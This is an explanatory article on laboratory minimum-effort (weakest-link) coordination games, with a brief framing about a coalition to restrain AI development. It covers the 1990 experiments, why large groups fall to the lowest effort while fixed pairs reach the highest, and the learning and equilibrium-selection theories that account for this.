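# Minimum-effort coordination experiments: group size, gradual growth and what they imply for an AI restraint coalition

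## What is a minimum-effort game?

In a minimum-effort game, each player chooses a level of effort, bears its cost alone, and earns a return that depends on the lowest effort anyone in the group has chosen. Economists also call it the weakest-link game. Since 1990 they have run it in laboratories, mostly to learn when people who would all gain from a high common effort manage to reach it without an agreement. The answer matters for work teams and disease control, and it would matter for a pact among states or companies to hold back AI development if a single holdout could undo the caution of the rest.

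The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 with a story about Anarchia, a circular island where each citizen owns a wedge of land running from the center to the sea. Anarchia has no government, so each citizen decides how high a dike to build against storms along their own stretch of shore. If the sea tops the lowest dike, the whole island floods, including the land behind the highest one.

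*Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a post on an economics blog, works through the owners' reasoning with four of them, Andy, Babs, Carl and Dawn. If Andy knows that the other three will build high, he will too, because he would rather stay dry than save some effort and flood. If he knows that Carl will build low, his land will flood whatever he does, so he might as well save himself the work. Everyone building high and everyone building low are therefore both stable outcomes once people expect them.

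Hirshleifer expected players to settle on the good pattern, and he repeated his argument for this in a textbook he later wrote with David Hirshleifer. In their two-player version, each player pays 1 to contribute and receives 2 only if both contribute. The Hirshleifers argue that if the players are going to match anyway, it is plausible that they match on the outcome both prefer. But this assumes that they will match. A player can agree that matching high is best for everybody and still not know whether the other player will do it.

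### The payoff rule

Most later experiments copy or adapt a version from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They dropped the dikes and asked each player for a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. In US cents, a player earns in each round:

**20 × (the lowest number anyone chose) − 10 × (the player's own number) + 60**

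Every extra step of effort costs the player 10 cents. Every step by which the group's minimum rises brings each player 20 cents. The 60 is a constant that keeps all earnings above zero. Group size appears nowhere in the rule, so a player in a pair and a player in a group of sixteen look at the same table:

| The group's minimum | You choose 1 | You choose 2 | You choose 3 | You choose 4 | You choose 5 | You choose 6 | You choose 7 |
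|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum 1** | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| **Minimum 2** | – | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| **Minimum 3** | – | – | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| **Minimum 4** | – | – | – | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| **Minimum 5** | – | – | – | – | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| **Minimum 6** | – | – | – | – | – | 120 | 110 |
| **Minimum 7** | – | – | – | – | – | – | 130 |

The blank cells are impossible, because the group's minimum can never be higher than your own number.

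If all players choose 7, each earns 130 cents. If you choose 7 and somebody else chooses 1, you earn 10 cents, because you pay for seven steps of effort and get the return on only one. If you choose 1, you earn 70 cents whatever the others do, because your own 1 is already the minimum.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used the same table with 40 cents subtracted from every cell. This kept the differences between cells, and so the incentives, the same, but a player who chose 7 when the minimum was 1 now lost 30 cents. Weber reports that the difference between small and large groups is much the same under either set of payoffs.

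### Seven equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. This game has seven, one for each number that the whole group can choose. Suppose everyone chooses 4 and earns 100 cents. A player who moves up to 5 pays another 10 cents without raising the minimum, so they earn 90. A player who moves down to 3 saves 10 cents but lowers the minimum and loses 20, so they also earn 90. The same holds at every level from 1 to 7, except that nobody can go above 7 or below 1. Outcomes in which the numbers differ are never equilibria, because anyone above the minimum is paying for effort that brings no return. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, give the general condition: the benefit of one more step in the minimum, here 20 cents, has to exceed the cost of one more step of effort, here 10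 cents.

So the seven equilibria lie along the diagonal of the table. When everyone chooses the same number, each player earns 60 cents plus 10 cents times that number, from 70 cents at 1 to 130 cents at 7. Every player is therefore better off at a higher common number. Economists call such equilibria Pareto-ranked, and the one where everyone chooses 7 is the efficient equilibrium.

All players do best when everyone chooses 7, and no one gains by then switching to another number. The game is still hard because a high choice earns little if someone else chooses low. The top row shows the payoffs when the group's minimum is 1. A 7 earns 10 cents, a 6 earns 20, and so on down to a 1, which earns 70. The choice with the best worst case is therefore 1, which is called the secure choice, and picking it on that basis is called the maximin rule. If every player follows this rule, the group ends up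 in the worst of the seven equilibria, and each member earns 60 cents a round less than they could have.

Suppose, for simplicity, that either all the other players choose 7, with probability *p*, or at least one of them chooses 1. Choosing 7 then earns 130*p* + 10(1 − *p*) cents on average, while choosing 1 earns 70 cents for certain. The two are equal when *p* is one half, because a player who chooses 7 instead of 1 stands to gain or lose the same amount, 60 cents. To earn more on average by choosing 7, a player therefore needs a better than even chance that every other player chooses 7, however large the group is.

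This doubt is called strategic uncertainty. A player knows the rules and the payoffs, and knows that everyone else knows them, but can't tell what the others will choose. This uncertainty can lower effort even when nobody in the group is selfish or confused. Weber notes that the players may all recognize the efficient equilibrium and still choose something below 7 because they are unsure of the others. *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's (2006) survey of the early experiments, includes in strategic uncertainty a player's beliefs about the others' understanding and attitude to risk, and about what those others believe in turn. Andy may trust Babs completely and still build low because he suspects that Babs doesn't trust Carl.

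Players could resolve much of this uncertainty by talking, but the standard experiment doesn't let them. They choose privately and at the same time, and between rounds they learn little more than the group's minimum. Economists call this tacit coordination: trying to match other people's choices without an agreement about what to do. In the laboratory, pairs who stay together usually reach 7, while large groups usually fall to 1.

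Devetag and Ortmann also point out that writers use "coordination failure" in two senses. It can mean that the players fail to match each other's choices, so that some of them waste effort. Van Huyck and his co-authors meant that the players fail to reach the best equilibrium, which is the usual meaning in work on this game. A group in which everyone chooses 1 every round has failed only in the second sense, because the players' choices match but they earn little more than half of what they could have.

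The incentive to play safe depends on the payoffs. Weber describes the minimum-effort game as a seven-level version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the best-known laboratory stag hunt, which Devetag and Ortmann reproduce, the joint choice pays 1,000 if both players make it and nothing to a player who makes it alone, while the safe choice always pays 800. The joint choice therefore has the higher expected payoff only if a player is more than 80 percent sure that the other will make it too. Caparrós and colleagues had some of their groups play a harsher version of the seven-level game, which an earlier team had devised. It has the same seven equilibria, but anyone who chooses above the minimum earns nothing, so a player who chooses 7 when the minimum is 6 gets zero instead of 110.

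Security alone is a crude guide to behavior. Devetag and Ortmann consider it a flaw that security always selects the low choice, however likely the high one is to succeed. A player who followed this criterion would choose 1 even if they were 99 percent sure that everyone else would choose 7.

### Why it is not a prisoner's dilemma

The minimum-effort game is easily mistaken for a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does better by defecting.

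In the minimum-effort game, a player who is certain that everyone else will choose 7 also chooses 7, because dropping to 1 would cut their earnings from 130 to 70. Weber likewise says that the game lacks the incentive problem of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once needs some kind of penalty or binding contract, because each player would like to break a promise to cooperate. In a minimum-effort game a believable promise is enough, because anyone who believes the others will keep it wants to keep it too. The difficulty is making the promise believable to every member of the group at once.

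Hirshleifer sorted public goods (things that benefit everybody in a group, whether or not they contributed) by how individual contributions combine. The benefit of a summation good, the kind textbooks usually describe, depends on the total of all contributions. The benefit of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, and that of a best-shot good on the largest. Defending a long front line is close to a weakest-link problem, while a search for a cure is closer to best-shot, since one success serves everyone.

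To show how this changes incentives, the table below keeps the 20, 10 and 60 of the 1990 rule and replaces only the word "lowest." It gives, in cents, what one member of a group of eight earns when the other seven all choose the same number. The middle row uses the average, which rises and falls with the total.

| The return depends on | You 7, others 7 | You 1, others 7 | You 7, others 1 | You 1, others 1 |
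|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort (weakest link) | 130 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Average effort (summation) | 130 | 175 | 25 | 70 |
| Highest effort (best shot) | 130 | 190 | 130 | 70 |

The summation row is an eight-player prisoner's dilemma. Choosing 1 gives a higher payoff than choosing 7 whether the others are at 7 (175 against 130) or at 1 (70 against 25). In the best-shot row, one player at 7 is enough for everybody. Each player does best to choose 7 if nobody else will and to leave it to someone else otherwise, so the players are likely to disagree over who should do it. The weakest-link row is the only one in which a player does best by matching the others.

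Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this ordering in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Their experiments strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding (enjoying a good while others pay for it) would be lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-shot goods. This does not conflict with the poor record of large groups in the 1990 game, because Harrison and Hirshleifer's subjects moved in sequence, and a player who has already seen the other's contribution is much less uncertain. A weakest-link good removes free riding but not doubt about what others will contribute, which is a separate obstacle.

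Many real goods fall between the types. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original article, Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for goods between two of them. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary total. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is the weakest link. If the weights decline from the smallest contribution to the largest, the smallest matters most but the others still count. Vaccination, which Caparrós and colleagues list as a real-world weakest-link problem, probably belongs here, since one person's refusal raises the risk for others without canceling the protection from everyone else's shots.

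The laboratory game also leaves out two complications of the island example. The first is that owners may disagree about how high to build. All players in the 1990 game have the same payoffs, so they all prefer that everyone choose 7. On a real island, one owner may have more to lose from a flood than another. Hirshleifer's correction analyzes the case of two such owners. Even if each is sure what the other will do, on their own they will build no higher than the lower of their preferred heights, because the owner who wants less has no reason to go higher and the other gains nothing by building above that. The efficient height is generally somewhere between the two preferred heights.

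*Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, by Brooks, raises the other problem, which is more awkward for the Anarchia story. A worried owner can build a dike around their whole plot, including the inland side. If two owners split a square island equally, each has a shoreline two side-lengths long, and enclosing a plot completely takes three. Going it alone therefore takes half as much wall again, but the owner no longer depends on the neighbor. Sharing a single outer dike is still cheaper, since it takes four side-lengths, against five if each owner protects their own land and the second uses the first one's inland wall. But sharing now only saves on construction, because either owner can keep their land dry alone. When members of a group are able and willing to protect themselves like this, a neighbor's low effort is no longer a reason to make a low effort too, and the minimum-effort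 game is the wrong model.

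## What happens to coordination as the group gets larger?

Participants in van Huyck and colleagues' 1990 experiment could protect themselves against someone else's low number only by choosing a low number themselves. Later experimenters have run variants of the game with groups of other sizes, so we can compare results across group sizes.

### Seven large groups

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. The subjects were Texas A&M University undergraduates in seven sessions of 14 to 16 people. Each session formed one group that stayed together for up to ten periods.

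Because the experimenters usually announced only the minimum, a subject who had chosen 7 and heard that the minimum was 1 couldn't tell whether one person had chosen 1 or ten had. In a few cases they announced everybody's choices, which seems to have made little difference. The stakes were fairly high for a student in 1987, who could earn from $5.74 to $35.30 in a typical two-hour session.

Very few people began with the secure choice. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford 1997) reports that 31 percent of subjects chose 7 in the first period and 2 percent chose 1. With about a hundred subjects, 2 percent is two people, so at least five of the seven groups must have started with a minimum above 1. *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri 2008) tested several accounts of how people make their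 first choice in five of these researchers' games. A model in which everyone aims for the best equilibrium fitted the data better than one in which everyone aims for the secure choice, with both models allowing for some people to err.

The good start didn't last, and from the fourth period on the minimum was 1 in every session. Individual choices fell more slowly. By the tenth period, 72 percent of subjects were choosing 1, the most common choice in every group, while the rest were still paying for extra effort that earned them nothing.

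The minimum doesn't show the typical choice, because a minimum of 1 could mean that one person chose 1 or that everyone did. One person can lower the minimum, but raising it requires everyone at the bottom to move up together. Weber notes that large groups that had reached the bottom did not recover.

### Making effort free, then charging for it again

One possible explanation is that the subjects hadn't understood the game. The experimenters could check this because several groups went on to play a version in which effort cost nothing instead of 10 cents a step. Each person then earned 60 cents plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, whatever their own number. Choosing 7 therefore never earned less than any other choice, even if somebody else chose 1.

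The subjects saw this quickly. In the first period with free effort, 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth period 96 percent did. Even then, at least one group must have had a minimum below 7, although choosing a lower number no longer saved any money.

The experimenters then restored the original payoffs and kept the groups the same. Almost everyone had been choosing 7 for several periods, but within five periods 84 percent had dropped to 1, a larger share than had reached 1 in ten periods the first time. Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty rather than misunderstanding, since behavior changed so sharply when the incentives did. He adds that the pattern doesn't seem to fade as people learn to expect it and may even grow stronger.

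The relapse is weaker evidence on whether a good record helps a group. These subjects had seen the group collapse under the original payoffs before they saw nearly everyone choose 7 when it was free. When the original payoffs came back, the collapse was the more relevant precedent. Choosing 7 for free also reveals little about what a person will do when it costs them 60 cents more than choosing 1. Weber's later sessions, in which groups grew from pairs, tested more directly whether a good record helps.

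### The same people in pairs

In a last stage, the experimenters split some of the groups into random pairs (and, in one case, a group of three). They restored the original payoffs and told each pair only its own minimum. Partners stayed together in one version and changed every period in the other.

Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached 7. Crawford reports a similar figure for individuals, with 90 percent of the subjects in fixed pairs reaching 7 within seven periods. These subjects had already watched a large group fall to 1 twice in the same session, yet most were still willing to risk high effort with one partner.

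Subjects in a pair can also find out more easily what the other person is doing. If Andy chooses 7 and hears that the minimum is 4, he knows that Babs chose 4. Babs learns only that Andy chose at least 4. If Andy keeps choosing 7, Babs will discover it as soon as she tries a higher number, because the minimum will rise with hers. Crawford thinks that only the fixed pairs in the experiment used their choices to influence what others would do later. Everyone else seems to have used past results mainly to predict the next one.

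The pairs that changed partners did much worse. Their choices drifted from period to period with no clear trend. Crawford points out that with these payoffs, a player who will meet a random partner does best to choose the population's median number. Moving up one step costs 10 cents for certain and earns 20 cents if the partner has chosen a number above the player's present one, so it pays on average if more than half of the possible partners are above. Moving down pays if more than half are below. One person choosing 1 barely affects the best choice here, whereas in a group of fifteen that person determines everyone's return.

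Playing in pairs prevented a collapse but was not enough on its own to reach the efficient equilibrium. The players who reached it also kept the same partner. Most of the figures people cite for "pairs" come from partners who stayed together, so they would be a poor guide to how two strangers do when they meet once.

Group size had little effect on how people started. In the first period of pairs with changing partners, 37 percent chose 7, compared with 31 percent in the large groups. Costa-Gomes and colleagues find that first choices in these games fit better if people think of the rest of the group as one person rather than as many people who decide separately. Someone who thinks this way would start a game with fifteen others much as they would start a game with one. But the comparison is flawed because pairs always came last, so players were new to the game in the large groups and had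 already played it many times when they were paired.

### From two to sixteen

The 1990 experiment tested no group sizes between two and fourteen. Weber filled part of this gap by collecting fifth-period minima from five papers, all of which used seven effort levels and payoffs similar to the original ones. Most of the pairs and some of the groups of three come from a study that Colin Camerer and Marc Knez published in 2000. The other groups of three and all the groups of six come from their 1994 experiment. The table below converts Weber's percentages into numbers of groups, and its last column gives the average minimum in each row.

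| Group size | Number of groups | Min. 7 | Min. 6 | Min. 5 | Min. 4 | Min. 3 | Min. 2 | Min. 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 37 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6.5 |
| **3** | 27 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 3.1 |
| **6** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.3 |
| **8** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| **9** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| **14–16** | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1.0 |

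Most of the drop in coordination comes between groups of two and groups of three. In the fifth period, 86 percent of pairs had a minimum of 7, against 18 percent of groups of three. None of the ten groups of six had a minimum of 7, and eight had a minimum of 1. Every group of eight or more had a minimum of 1.

Only groups of three had clearly mixed results. Five were at the top, ten were at the bottom and twelve were in between. It is hard to tell where those twelve were heading because the table shows only the fifth period, and the fixed pairs in the 1990 experiment took up to seven periods before 90 percent of their members chose 7. Some of the groups of three may still have been climbing, though the results from the large groups give little reason to expect it.

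Above six players, the minimum is already at or near 1, the lowest the game allows, so it can hardly fall further as groups grow. Groups of eight and sixteen both end up at 1, so we can't tell from the table whether coordination is harder for sixteen people than for eight. Fifth-period minima also wouldn't show whether larger groups fall faster or would need a bigger change in payoffs to recover.

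The table also includes few large groups. It has 64 groups of two or three people but only 24 larger ones, two of which had nine players. If one in four groups of six could reach 7, ten failures in a row would still happen about 6 percent of the time. If one in five groups of eight or more could do it, fourteen failures in a row would happen about 4 percent of the time. The results are good evidence that large groups rarely succeed under these conditions, but weaker evidence for Weber's word "impossible." The table has no groups of four, five or seven, so it can't establish a precise threshold.

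The rows also come from different laboratories, with different subjects and somewhat different procedures. This affects the comparison between pairs and the largest groups less than comparisons involving the sizes in between, because the 1990 experiment put the same people in both pairs and the largest groups. All the groups of six come from one paper and all the groups of eight from another.

### Does the pattern hold up?

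The result has held up well among students. Camerer and Knez replicated the success of the fixed pairs. As a control for his work on growth, Weber ran five new groups of 12, using 60 undergraduates from Stanford, Caltech and Carnegie Mellon, and none reached a minimum above 1 in twelve periods. His subjects played with the lower payoffs described earlier, and were told that each person's number stood for the time they contributed to a section of a joint report. Crawford, writing in the 1990s, thought the results were replicable. He cites other researchers' experiments with games like the large-group one, and says that informal versions easily produce the same result.

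The players at these American universities were undergraduates, so the sessions can't show how much the result depends on age or background. Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller (2024) study group size, age and incentives among younger players in *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers*. The numbers in the table are results for students playing a particular game, with payoffs close to those of 1990.

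The payoff rule matters a great deal, as another experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil shows. In the experiment, published in 1991, people played in groups of nine and their earnings depended on the group's median choice, the middle one when all nine are ranked. Each person earned 10 cents times the median, plus 60 cents, minus 5 cents times the square of the distance between their own number and the median. As in the minimum-effort game, each person earned 130 cents if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1.

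Crawford compares the two rules to a faculty meeting that all the members want to start on time, though none of them wants to wait for the others. Under the minimum rule, the meeting can't begin until the last person arrives, so one latecomer delays everyone. Under the median rule, it begins when half the members are there.

In the first period, only 15 percent of subjects in the groups of nine chose 7, about half the share in the large groups of 1990, which played the minimum-effort game. But with minor exceptions, each group settled within five or ten periods on the median it had started with, rather than falling to 1. All six groups that played this version by itself started below 7 and stayed there, so they too missed the best outcome. By contrast, the two groups of nine in Weber's table, whose earnings depended on the minimum, were both at 1 by the fifth period.

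## Why do larger groups do worse?

The payoff table is the same for every group size, so larger groups must do worse because of what players expect of one another, or because of how the minimum moves as they revise those expectations. Economists have several explanations, most of which imply that effort will fall in large groups. The explanations differ on why pairs reach 7 and on whether a large group that reached 7 could stay there.

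### How much trust a 7 requires

To prefer 7 to 1 under the 1990 payoffs, a player needs at least an even chance that every other player will choose 7. In a pair, the other player must therefore choose 7 with a probability of at least 0.50. In a group of three, both of the others must choose 7. If they decide independently and are equally likely to choose it, each must do so with a probability of at least 0.71, the square root of one half. In a group of *n*, the minimum is one half to the power 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.91 for eight players and 0.95 for fifteen.

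A player can therefore sensibly choose 7 with one partner but not with fourteen, even if their opinion of people in general is the same. Crawford adds that these beliefs confirm themselves. If people think 7 is a bad bet in a large group, they choose lower numbers, which makes 7 a bad bet.

This calculation leaves out the five numbers between 1 and 7, which many subjects chose. Of the 107 people who started the large-group game, 33 chose 7, 10 chose 6, 34 chose 5, 18 chose 4 and only 12 chose a lower number. Crawford interprets the peak at 5 as a cautious but optimistic response from people who could see that 7 was best but weren't sure that everyone else could.

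Suppose we form groups of different sizes by drawing at random from these 107 first choices. The table gives the average minimum in such groups, and the number that would earn a player the most on average against the other members.

| Group size | Trust needed in each other player to prefer 7 to 1 | Average minimum in the first period | Best number to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.50 | 4.4 | 5 |
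| **3** | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5 |
| **6** | 0.87 | 3.2 | 4 |
| **8** | 0.91 | 2.9 | 3 |
| **15** | 0.95 | 2.3 | 2 |

Someone who chooses 7 earns about 95 cents on average in such a pair and about 37 cents in such a group of fifteen, while the secure choice of 1 earns 70 cents in both. This happens even if people in the larger group are no more timid. A larger group is more likely to include one of the few people who start low, and that person sets the minimum for everybody. In a group of fifteen, this brings the minimum most of the way down from 7 to 1 before anyone has learned from playing.

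The arithmetic doesn't explain people's first choices well. If each person independently has a 31 percent chance of choosing 7, the rate observed, the chance that fourteen others all choose it is less than one in ten million. Yet 33 people chose 7, which is the best choice only if everyone else chooses it too. Either they didn't calculate this, or they expected the others to think as they did, in which case the others' choices aren't independent and group size matters less.

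More experienced subjects may have recognized that group size matters. When the experimenters made effort costly again after the periods in which it was free, 25 percent of subjects in the large groups started at an effort of 7 and 37 percent started at 1. When some of these subjects then played in pairs, a larger share started at 7, including 42 percent of those with a fixed partner, although Crawford notes that a second collapse might have been expected to make them more pessimistic.

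### How scattered choices pull the minimum down

A low first minimum doesn't explain why groups kept falling. Suppose everyone in a large group chooses 7, and then Andy drops to 6. He earns 120 cents instead of 130, but the players who stayed at 7 earn only 110. In biological models, strategies spread when they earn more than others, so Andy's lower number would spread even though it loses him money. Crawford showed in 1991 that 1 is the only number in the large-group game that players choosing a different number can't displace in this way.

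Unlike mutants in an evolutionary model, people choose deliberately, so someone needs a reason to be the first to lower their number. Crawford's explanation is that players choose their numbers but not the beliefs behind them, and two players who have seen the same past minima may expect different results in the next round. If one expects the minimum to fall, it makes sense for that player to choose a lower number, which makes the minimum fall.

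He outlined a learning model on this basis in 1991, developed it in 1995, and compared it with its rivals in 1997. Each player starts with a number that reflects a private guess about the others. After each period, the player moves part of the way toward the minimum they have just heard, with some error:

**next choice = last choice + β × (last minimum − last choice) + error**

Here β is a fraction between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly players respond to the latest minimum. The errors represent differences in how players interpret what they have seen. They are independent across players and shrink toward zero as players learn to predict one another. The published version also allows for a common trend that fades over time.

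Without errors, the minimum would never move. If the four dike owners start with Andy at 7, Babs at 6, Carl at 5 and Dawn at 4, and β is one half, they choose 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 in the next period and 4.75, 4.5, 4.25 and 4 in the one after that. The model allows fractions, which Crawford rounds when he compares it with the data. The other three keep moving toward Dawn's number without going below it, so the group settles at 4. Scattered first choices alone would therefore leave each group at its starting minimum, but the large groups did not stay at theirs.

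Suppose that Carl becomes pessimistic in the second period and chooses 3.5 instead of 4.5. The minimum falls to 3.5, and the others begin moving toward it. If Andy had been too optimistic by the same amount, the minimum would have stayed at 4. Upward errors raise the minimum only when everyone at the bottom makes them together and nobody else goes lower. In the large groups with costly effort, the minimum rose only once in 102 periods, by a single step.

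A larger group has more chances of a downward error. If *L* players are above the minimum and each has a chance *z* of going below it, the minimum falls with probability 1 − (1 − *z*)^*L*. Crawford calculates that with fourteen such players, the minimum falls in a quarter of periods if each has a 2 percent chance of going too low, and in 69 percent if each has an 8 percent chance. With only one player above the minimum, as in a pair, the figures are 2 and 8 percent. In the first run of the large-group game, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 periods in which it had room to fall, which is also 69 percent. Modest disagreement among individuals is therefore enough to produce the observed rate.

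Size also affects how far the minimum falls. If two people aim at the same number and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one step, the lower of their choices is about 0.6 steps below the target on average. With fifteen people, the lowest choice is about 1.7 steps below on average. The group then starts the next period from that lower number.

A group's effort falls until its members' errors become negligible, then stays constant. Crawford proved that if the errors die out fast enough, choices are certain to converge on one of the game's equilibria, though chance determines which. A large group could in principle learn quickly enough to stop at 4 or 5, but with seven effort levels and fifteen people, effort usually falls to 1 before the errors die out.

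The same model explains why the groups of nine whose pay depended on the median stayed at their initial median. Errors above and below the median tend to cancel, so they don't push it consistently in either direction.

### Group size times the cost of effort

Other theorists look for a property of the payoffs, rather than the path a group takes, that favors one equilibrium over another. One such property is risk dominance, part of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of how players select an equilibrium. Roughly, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if playing it is the best choice under a wider range of beliefs about what the others will do. In a pair choosing between 7 and 1, 7 is better when the partner's chance of choosing it is above one half and 1 is better when it is below, so risk dominance favors neither. In a group of fifteen, 7 is better only if each other player's chance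 of choosing it is above 0.95, so risk dominance favors 1.

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, which picks the equilibrium that is best for everybody. In this game that is always 7. Crawford checked both principles against the first choices. Random guessing would match 14 percent of them, and payoff dominance matched more than twice as many, both in large groups and in pairs with changing partners. Without payoff dominance, the theory implies 1 in large groups, where almost nobody started, and 4 in pairs, which matched 17 percent. But the large groups ended up at 1, as risk dominance predicts.

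A second way to compare equilibria uses what the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called a potential. This is a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes their choice. In the minimum-effort game, the potential is the benefit of a step times the minimum effort, minus the cost of a step times the sum of everyone's efforts.

Suppose everyone in a group starts at effort level 1 and members move up to level 2 one at a time. Each mover except the last pays 10 cents and gains nothing, because somebody is still at 1. The last mover pays 10 cents and gains 20. The movers' changes add up to zero in a pair (a loss of 10 and a gain of 10), but to a loss of 130 cents in a group of fifteen (fourteen losses of 10 and one gain of 10). If the fifteen then move back down one at a time, the first to drop loses 10 cents and the other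 fourteen each gain 10.

When all *n* players choose the same number *e*, the potential is (benefit − *n* × cost) × *e*. It is highest at 7 if *n* times the cost of a step is less than the benefit, and highest at 1 if it is more. With a cost of 10 cents and a benefit of 20, a pair is on the borderline, and for any larger group the potential is highest at 1. For it to be highest at 7, the cost of a step would have to be below 2.5 cents in a group of eight and below about 1.3 cents in a group of fifteen. This condition is much stricter than the one for 7 to be an equilibrium, which is only that the cost is below the benefit.

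Ordinary game theory doesn't imply that people will maximize the potential. Models of noisy choice connect the potential to behavior. In these models, players favor numbers with higher expected payoffs but don't always choose the best one. In the logit version, the odds of choosing one number over another depend on the difference in their expected payoffs, divided by a measure of noise. In a logit equilibrium, players choose this way and everybody's expectations about the others are correct.

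In *Minimum-effort coordination games* (2001), Anderson, Goeree and Holt proved that the game has only one logit equilibrium, although it has a continuum of Nash equilibria when players can choose any level of effort. The logit equilibrium maximizes a "stochastic" potential, which is the ordinary potential plus a term that is larger when choices are more spread out. As the noise vanishes, the equilibrium approaches an outcome analogous to the risk-dominant one in games with two players and two choices. Caparrós and colleagues reach the same result for groups of eight with the 1990 payoffs, where risk dominance and logit equilibrium with almost no noise both select the worst of the seven equilibria.

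The cost condition fits what happened when the experimenters made effort free. A cost of zero meets the condition for any group, and nearly everyone chose 7 until the cost returned. Other experimenters have varied the cost in smaller steps, which is a stricter test.

### Pairs, speed and history

None of these accounts predicts that fixed pairs will reach 7. With the 1990 payoffs, risk dominance favors no number in a pair and the potential is the same at every common number, so these accounts give pairs no reason to move up or down. This fits the results for players who changed partners, whose choices drifted in no clear direction, but not for those who kept the same partner, whose choices rose.

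Crawford's model also needs an extra assumption to explain pairs, because his basic rule would make their effort fall too, only more slowly. He therefore adds that a player at the minimum of a pair knows that they may have set it alone, and so tends to try a higher number. The data on changing partners support this, since subjects at their pair's minimum raised their choice by 1.1 steps on average, while those above it lowered theirs by 1.0. But these changes roughly cancel out, so they don't produce a rise in effort. He leaves fixed pairs, whose members try to influence each other, out of the model.

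The payoffs suggest why such attempts were worth making. A player who stays at 7 while the partner stays at 1 earns 10 cents a period instead of 70, but earns 130 once the partner moves up to 7. Over ten periods, staying at 7 breaks even if the partner takes five periods to move up and is profitable if the partner moves sooner. In a group of fifteen, it is profitable only if all fourteen others move up in time. A player with a new partner every period has no one to wait for. On this reading, pairs succeed because a fixed partner can be worth waiting for, a motive the noisy-choice account leaves out.

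Accounts that only compare equilibria don't describe change over time, so they can't explain how fast effort falls in large groups. Anderson, Goeree and Holt, in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, model that change by letting players move toward higher payoffs with random error. They prove that this process is stable in every game that has a potential, but the proof doesn't show that it settles within four periods. Crawford's model does fit the speed. Crawford finds that a simpler learning rule, in which people repeat whatever has paid them well, adjusts about ten times too slowly, and thinks this is because subjects understood their best reply and didn't have to find it by trial and error.

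Crawford's model fits better, but it has more adjustable numbers. Risk dominance has none and logit equilibrium has one, while Crawford estimates the spread of first choices, the response to the last minimum and the decline of the errors from the same experiments he wants to explain. He doesn't regard this as a defect, because he thinks theory alone can't determine how uncertain people will be about one another.

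The accounts differ most over the role of history. Goeree and Holt (2005) sort the dynamic models of these games roughly into evolutionary, adaptive and noisy-learning ones, and Crawford's comparison shows why the type matters. In one family of evolutionary models, people keep making rare random switches forever. If pay depends on the minimum, a group in these models eventually spends nearly all its time at an effort of 1, wherever it started. The models predict this for three players as well as for fifteen, which fits badly with the five groups of three that were at 7 in the fifth period. Crawford concedes, though, that no amount of real data can refute a prediction about the long run.

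Logit equilibrium does depend on group size, but history has no lasting effect in it either. Because the noise never goes away and there is only one equilibrium, a large group that started at 7 would drift down. In Crawford's model, such a group would stay at 7 if its members had first become sure enough of what the others would do. His estimates for the 1990 and 1991 experiments favor his model, since they show uncertainty starting high and declining steadily to zero.

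The relapse after the free periods doesn't show which of the two views is right, since those groups had already collapsed once under the same payoffs. A cleaner test needs a large group that has reached 7 while effort is costly, and none of the seven groups did that. Weber extended Crawford's model to work out how an experimenter might produce such a group.

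## When do large groups succeed without growing from a small one?

Slowly adding members to a pair is one of fourteen changes to coordination games that Devetag and Ortmann list as raising effort. Others include a lower cost of effort, more rounds, better feedback and letting the players talk. They think coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule" in both experiments and everyday life. Colin Camerer, whose experiments with Marc Knez supplied many of the groups in Weber's table, had written in 2003 that such failure is common.

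Devetag and Ortmann reason that effort in the 1990 groups fell to 1 under rather special conditions. The players couldn't talk, usually learned only the group's minimum effort, and had just ten rounds. Effort usually rises when experimenters relax one of these conditions. Most of these changes also make the laboratory more like everyday life, where people talk, watch each other and meet again, so coordination should fail less often outside the laboratory.

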